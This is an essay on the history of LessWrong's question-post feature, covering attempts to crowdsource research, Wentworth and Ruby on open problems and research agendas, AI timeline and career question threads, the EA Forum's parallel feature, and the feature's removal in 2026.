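Six weeks in a pandemic is an unusual test because volunteers were tired and worried, and professional researchers worldwide were working on the same problems. None of the three updates offered a bounty, so the agenda provides little evidence about whether money would have helped. But it is evidence against the idea that people weren't doing research on LessWrong because nobody had told them what was needed, or because they doubted that anyone would read the result.

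That autumn, Elizabeth was looking for people to test Knowledge Bootstrapping, a method meant to help people get started in an unfamiliar field without deferring too much to credentials. One part of the method, she explained in *Open and Welcome Thread October 2020* (2020), was to break a large question into many smaller ones. The team had built related questions so that different people could take different parts, but in Elizabeth's method the same person splits the question and answers the parts, so nobody has to explain the large question to a stranger.

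### Ruby's verdict

Ruby, who had reviewed the first three months of question posts in 2019, gave a broader verdict in a comment on a post by John Wentworth, a researcher who often writes on the forum. Wentworth published the post on 9 November 2020, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

Ruby wrote that Open Questions had "failed", in quotation marks, because it had not fulfilled the team's highest hopes. Full-time researchers were not posting parts of their work as questions for people on LessWrong to spend days, weeks or months answering. Ruby's examples were researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large funder; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment; and AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI.

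The forum's posts that week fit this description. GreaterWrong's archive page for 7 to 11 November lists 50 posts, eight of them questions. Wentworth asked what advanced social technology would look like, which anyone could speculate about, and received 44 comments. Another user received no comments after asking what fraction of the findings in Dan Ariely's *Irrational Game*, a card game based on behavioural experiments, had failed to replicate. Answering that would have meant looking up the attempts to repeat each experiment.

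Ruby thought one of the largest causes was how much context a volunteer needs before they can help. They have to know why the question is interesting, what kinds of answers would be useful and how to find them. At best, this means the asker has to explain a large part of their current project, and at worst the volunteer has to study for months or years. The problem had come up repeatedly when Ruby interviewed researchers connected with LessWrong and effective altruism. The difficulty of explaining a question was one of several obstacles in the 2019 review, and by 2020 Ruby had put it near the top.

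This explanation only partly fits the coronavirus agenda, because everyone knew why its questions were interesting and volunteers still left most of the work to Elizabeth. The other two parts of Ruby's definition fit better. The agenda often left people to work out the method for themselves. Someone who was asked about the economic effects of a three-month quarantine, for example, would not have known whether Elizabeth wanted a forecast of unemployment or a list of industries likely to collapse, or how an amateur should produce either.

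### What an open problem has to do

Wentworth's post, *Open Problems Create Paradigms* (2020), grew out of a conversation with Ruby, and Wentworth gave Ruby at least half the credit for the ideas. Wentworth uses "open problem" broadly, to include research agendas, project proposals and challenges, and says these all serve four functions.

The first is to define the problem so that anyone who understands the explanation can recognise a solution. Wentworth illustrates how hard this can be with embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. If 50 researchers had to judge whether a proposal solved one of its problems, they would probably disagree.

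The second function is to provide context by explaining why the problem is valuable, why it is hard, and what people have already tried. This context also helps test the definition. If solving a slightly different problem would be worth much less, there is good reason to state the problem this way.

Third, an open problem gives newcomers somewhere to start. They can use an explanation of why existing techniques fall short to see which techniques to learn and where those fail.

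The fourth function is to make solving a problem a way to earn status. Solving it will impress people only if many of them know that the problem is difficult and important, and know that others know it too.

Wentworth argued that problems with all four features could turn a scattered subject into a field with a paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared questions, methods and standards that let scientists work without arguing about fundamentals. A good writer with a large audience and a good set of problems might even start a field from nothing.

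Wentworth acknowledged that the fourth function favours problems that are easy to explain. These reach more people and so bring more status, even when a problem that is harder to explain would be more valuable to solve. Wentworth tentatively proposed a general framework for identifying important problems and recognising solutions, which people could trust without understanding each problem. Votes and comments on LessWrong already favoured questions that most readers could follow, so a forum without such a framework would tend to reward those questions over more valuable ones.

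### Ruby's replacement and the objections to it

Ruby proposed a second version of the platform, built around research agendas. Each agenda would be a set of open questions and a method for answering them. A very small number of people would own it and commit to working hard on it, whereas question posts relied on many people each giving a little attention. The owners would write up the background, or at least enough for a newcomer to know what to study. Anyone could read a researcher's agenda to learn what they were doing, and might then join in.

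Bundling questions reduces the time spent on context per question. Suppose an asker needs 20 hours to explain a project, and each question within it would take ten hours to answer. For one question, the explanation takes twice as long as the work it saves. If 20 questions share the same background, it takes one hour per question. Bundling also saves answerers time, because someone who answers all 20 questions learns the background once, while 20 strangers who take one each must all learn it. This is a good reason to want a few committed people, but relying on them gives up much of the original attraction of question posts, which was that someone with a free weekend could do a useful piece of serious research.

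Ruby hoped that successful agendas would eventually grow into paradigms, but thought Wentworth had made this sound too easy. Following Kuhn, Ruby argued that a new field needs an achievement striking enough to make researchers leave their current approach for the new one, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Ruby thought the work on embedded agency might qualify, but it had taken a lot of effort. Ruby also wanted more emphasis on shared methods. Most research of interest to the community had no agreed questions, methods or standards for answers, and Ruby did not expect agreement to come quickly.

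One commenter, who worked on AI alignment and enjoyed formulating open problems more than solving them, said that someone without status finds it "ridiculously hard" to get anyone to care about a new problem. Even getting feedback was difficult, let alone getting people to work on the problem. Wentworth had described a reward for solving problems, but there was none for posing them, so well-known researchers are too busy with their own work to write problems up, and newcomers with ideas either keep quiet or hear nothing back.

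This objection also applies to Ruby's proposal, because a better page for research agendas would help a newcomer explain a problem but would not give anyone a reason to read the explanation. Another commenter was more hopeful that open problems could also bring credit to the people who formulate them, and suggested letting users rank the most important problems on their profiles.

Someone else argued that solutions create paradigms by introducing concepts and methods that others go on to use. The same commenter thought that even a solution might not be enough to create one, and gave the example of logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In the commenter's view, it had solved an important open problem, but in a way that did not seem to help with further ones. Another commenter warned that researchers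 who share a method also share its blind spots, and may start to reject good work because its form is unfamiliar.

### Whether the team built it

The team does not appear to have built Ruby's feature. A new user, weathersystems, wrote in *Open and Welcome Thread—May 2021* (2021) that Ruby had "sketched" something called Research Agendas and that it seemed quite useful. LessWrong staff answered questions in the thread about a missing tag and a post that appeared twice on the front page, but nobody from the team replied that the feature existed or was on its way.

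Weathersystems had been working on a wiki for questions. When two people asked the same thing in different words, the wiki would keep both pages but move all the answers to one of them. This would have dealt with the scattered answers that the contributor to the coronavirus threads had complained about, but it would not have helped find anyone to do the research. Weathersystems became less sure that the wiki was needed after learning that Stack Exchange already let people edit each other's answers.

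LessWrong has a tag page called *Research Agendas*, the name Ruby chose. It has a short description, which a user last edited in September 2021, and a list of posts in which researchers set out their plans or discuss other people's. Several of the posts, including the first part of the work on embedded agency, are older than Ruby's proposal. Readers can use the page to find out what some alignment researchers are trying to do, which was one of Ruby's aims. But it is a list of ordinary posts, and a volunteer who wants to take on part of an agenda still has to contact its author and ask.

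## Questions about AI timelines and careers, 2019 to 2026

Few people would research a stranger's question, but many were happy to say what they thought or what had worked for them. Opinions, advice and personal experience already made up much of Ruby's 2019 count, and people kept asking for them until the feature closed. Questions about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) and careers, especially in AI safety, came up year after year.

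### A reaction to GPT-2

On 15 February 2019, the user jimrandomh asked, "How does OpenAI's language model affect our AI timeline estimates?" OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, which wrote surprisingly good short stories and broke records on several language tests. The question has 50 points and seven replies on LessWrong's *AI Timelines* list, and two of the replies were answers.

In the first, orthonormal put little extra probability on the next year. GPT-2 and AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, got impressive results from fairly simple tricks and a great deal of computing power, without really reasoning about consequences. But orthonormal moved the forecast earlier, because one new trick for that kind of reasoning, combined with the same computing power, might be enough.

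The other answerer, Darmani, distrusted demos, arguing that systems never work as well when outsiders choose the inputs. Replies pointed out that OpenAI had also published a large batch of text generated without any prompt, and that nobody can cherry-pick results on a standard test.

Nobody gave a date or a probability, so readers could learn why a forecast had changed but not by how much. orthonormal returned to the subject in ordinary posts about AlphaStar that November and the GPT models in July 2020. Each scored more than twice as many points as the question. People answered similarly on the Effective Altruism Forum after ChatGPT came out. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, one person said their estimate had barely changed, because they had seen other language models, but that short timelines now felt much more real.

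### The forecasting thread of 2020

In August 2020, readers were discussing a post in which Alex Irpan updated his AI timeline. One of them plotted his forecasts, and the graph made it obvious that his older forecast put a 40% chance on a single five-year window, which another reader hadn't noticed in the text. They decided that more people should draw their timelines, and that a question post was the place to do it.

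Ben Pace, Daniel Kokotajlo and a member of Ought, which was building a forecasting tool called Elicit, set up *Forecasting Thread* (2020). Every answer had to be a forecast of when human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive. Participants entered probabilities for different date ranges into Elicit, such as 50% before 2050. Elicit turned these into a curve, which participants posted with their reasons.

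The user datscilly started from a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time has a 50% chance of lasting that long again. AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 64 years before the forecast, so the rule puts the chance that AGI takes more than *t* further years at 64/(64 + *t*). That gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. datscilly combined this with an estimate that predicted AGI much sooner, which assumed existing methods would be enough.

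One reader objected that the rule should count researchers' working years instead of calendar years. This would make the forecast much shorter, because most of the work had happened in the previous decade. Another pointed out that the rule makes AGI more likely to arrive in the next three months than in any later three months, although people had good reasons to think it was not that close.

Ethan Perez instead split the problem into stages. He gave a 3/4 chance that researchers would get a language model with human-level language ability by scaling up and combining existing techniques, a 2/3 chance that they could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could then add the ability to act. The product is a 1/4 chance of reaching AGI this way, most likely around 2029. Perez spread the other 3/4 evenly over the rest of the century, with some left over for later or never.

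Kokotajlo had one of the earliest forecasts, with even odds of AGI by late 2034, and Pace wanted to bet against it. Because everyone had given probabilities for the same range of years, another participant could work out fair terms for a bet between Kokotajlo and a user called SDM. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39%, and SDM put it at 5%. The midpoint is 22%, so SDM would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. By their own estimates, each could expect to gain $17.

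SDM accepted the bet, but Kokotajlo thought winning would be worth almost nothing to him, because if AGI came that soon he would either be dead or have much less need for money. That November he asked two more questions about how someone with short timelines could bet on them, which received 16 and 7 replies.

*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review by the thread's organiser from Ought, counted 14 forecasters. Their combined forecast, weighted by the votes each answer received, had a median of 20 June 2047. The organiser shared the figures mostly out of curiosity, because people had not all forecast the same thing. Some predicted when AI would transform the economy, while Mati Roy predicted when it would beat humans at every task. He gave only a 21% chance of this happening by 2100, then realised that he expected AI to beat humans at every game much sooner. Since a game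 is just a task with clear rules, he had really been forecasting how long people would take to specify what they wanted.

The organiser thought the loose wording had worked surprisingly well because it brought out differences like these. A commenter on the review agreed that people needed a shared definition, but didn't think the numbers meant anything without one. The weighting is also doubtful, since votes measure what readers liked and are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting record.

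The thread was more useful for comparing reasons. Two people changed their forecasts in the comments. Pace lowered his 30% chance that humanity would agree to hold off building AGI after another user called it "wildly optimistic". Perez raised his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 5% to 15% after feedback from a colleague. He later wished for an easy way to average his forecast with datscilly's. Someone from Ought did it for him, and his median moved from 2046 to 2040.

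Some participants also revised their forecasts. A year later, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, and another participant's median eventually moved from 2079 to about 2060. In a follow-up *Forecasting Thread* on existential risk, one forecaster drew partly on the timelines thread but warned readers to give the result very little weight.

### Asking for arguments

By December 2024, many people on LessWrong expected AGI within five years. Kaj Sotala thought they seldom explained why, and posted the question *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* He contrasted their view with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years away, depending on the question's wording.

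The question received 79 replies, about nine of them full answers. One argued that language models mainly lacked a memory for events, which would be fairly easy to add. Another concentrated its forecast on 2025 to 2029, reasoning that companies could not keep increasing their spending on computing at the same rate for much longer.

The shortest forecast came from the user Carl, who gave a 20% chance of superintelligence between January and August 2026. Carl assumed that AI's ability would take a year to double and that each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. These times (one year, six months, three months and so on) add up to two years, and Carl thought at least half of the first year had already passed. Carl also listed weak points in the argument, including the unsupported assumption that AI twice as smart would do research twice as fast. August 2026 passed without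 superintelligence, the outcome Carl had considered more likely.

Three of the people who answered kept part of their argument private. One had an unfinished draft and offered to send it to anyone who asked. Another worried that a convincing account of how to reach AGI would help people build it. Sotala had asked for the strongest arguments, and some of them may have been in private messages.

The answers don't seem to have changed his mind. In April 2025, he published an ordinary post arguing that AGI still needed qualitative breakthroughs, and it received 52 comments. On 5 June 2026, a month before the last question post, someone asked whether robotics research brings AGI closer. The question received three replies.

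Forecast timelines were still getting shorter in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project, which regularly updates its forecasts, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

### Career questions

LessWrong's *Careers* list includes dozens of question posts. These eight are about AI safety work or how AI will affect jobs.

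| Asked | Question | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | How can I help research Friendly AI? | 3 |
| August 2021 | How should my timelines influence my career choice? | 10 |
| July 2022 | Which one of these two academic routes should I take to end up in AI Safety? | 2 |
| November 2022 | Should I pursue a PhD? | 8 |
| March 2023 | When will computer programming become an unskilled job (if ever)? | 55 |
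| March 2023 | Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US or UK? | 1 |
| May 2023 | What should my college major be if I want to do AI alignment research? | 7 |
| July 2024 | What other lines of work are safe from AI automation? | 35 |

The two questions with the most replies were about the future of work in general, a topic any reader could have an opinion on. People asking about their own next step got at most ten replies. That may be enough, since a reply from someone who has been through the visa process, for example, is more useful than many guesses.

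Experienced people also posted advice unprompted. John Wentworth's 2021 guide to getting into independent alignment research scored 356 points, far more than any of the eight questions. Martín Soto published his own guide to moving into theoretical AI safety ten weeks after asking about the two academic routes.

In July 2022, someone asked about an argument they had heard for planning careers around short AI timelines. According to the argument, if AGI comes soon, the field of AI alignment will still be small and the easiest useful work may not have been done. The asker wanted to know whether the argument was valid and how strong it was, and explained that it fails if extra researchers don't become less useful as the field grows. The question was well scoped and received three replies on LessWrong.

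Someone who gets several answers can see where people with different experience agree. *Every Forum post on EA career choice and job search*, a guide for the Effective Altruism Forum, labels the question posts so that readers know to concentrate on the replies.

But readers can't easily tell who is replying, or who has stayed silent. Votes show which advice sounded right, and people whose career change failed may no longer be on the site to describe it. Green noticed this problem in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of mid-life career changes. Some commenters wrote as if getting into Harvard or Google were no big deal, and seemed to come from "a different universe of achievement". Green advised readers who wouldn't get into such places to think carefully before trying to move into an effective altruist organisation. Someone who read only the other comments might have felt much more confident.

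### The Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum ran on a copy of LessWrong's code, so its team could adopt question posts almost at once, in December 2018. The team hoped questions would help newcomers and encourage knowledgeable members to write things that others needed. The team also thought that the person who knows a question is important is unlikely to be the best person to answer it, and hoped the feature would connect the two people.

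The clearest example of matching was between people and jobs. In May 2022, a user posted the question "Who wants to be hired?", which people looking for work could answer better than anyone else. It received 99 comments and is on the EA Forum's *Hiring* list.

Questions that needed a particular expert received fewer comments. On the EA Forum, a March 2024 question about what people were thinking of writing received 77 comments. A July 2024 question about how much difference various AI safety professionals make received two, and a September 2025 request for non-technical reading on AI received none.

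One user later suggested a separate tab for open research questions, so that anyone with free time could pick one up. A member of the forum's team liked the idea, but said the team had already tried threads for requesting posts and didn't know whether anything valuable had come of them. According to comments on *EA Forum Update* (2026), the team began building a new codebase in June 2026.

### The end of the feature on LessWrong

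The LessWrong team does not appear to have published usage figures for question posts since 2019, but a few samples give some idea. Three of the 50 posts that LessWrong lists for 29 to 31 December 2025 were questions. That is one a day, the same rate as in early 2019, but a smaller share than in a sample from November 2020, when eight of 50 posts were questions. None of the 50 highest-scoring posts from the first five months of 2026 was a question.

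Some questions stayed active for years. Mark Xu's "What are your greatest one-shot life improvements?", from 2020, was still among the recently active questions on LessWrong in July 2024, with 169 replies. People can add to a question like that whenever they find something that works.

At launch, the option to ask a question was in the user menu. Later, asking became a little less direct, because users had to start a new post and then choose a tab for questions. In March 2026, the team released a redesigned editor that hid all of a post's settings until the writer opened them. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes the redesign. The option to ask a question disappeared that summer.

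The change confused people. In *Are questions allowed on LessWrong?*, one commenter said the site still supported questions, and another noticed that the FAQ still described the missing menu option. The original poster thought most of the activity on the old questions page was four years old, although someone had asked a question the month before.

People can still ask questions in an ordinary post, as they could before the question feature launched in December 2018. A team member acknowledged in 2019 that the site never strictly needed the feature, which was partly a signal that questions were welcome.

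The 2026 thread's advice to try an AI chatbot first also changes which questions are worth posting. The commenter who thought the site still supported questions said people appreciated ones that brought out information hard to find elsewhere. One of the original poster's examples was why their model had learned faster from reinforcement learning, which tells a model only whether a long attempt succeeded, than from training on every word of an example. A chatbot could at least start to answer that. It would be less help with questions about how a particular forecaster's view had changed, or what happened to people who left their jobs to work on AI safety.
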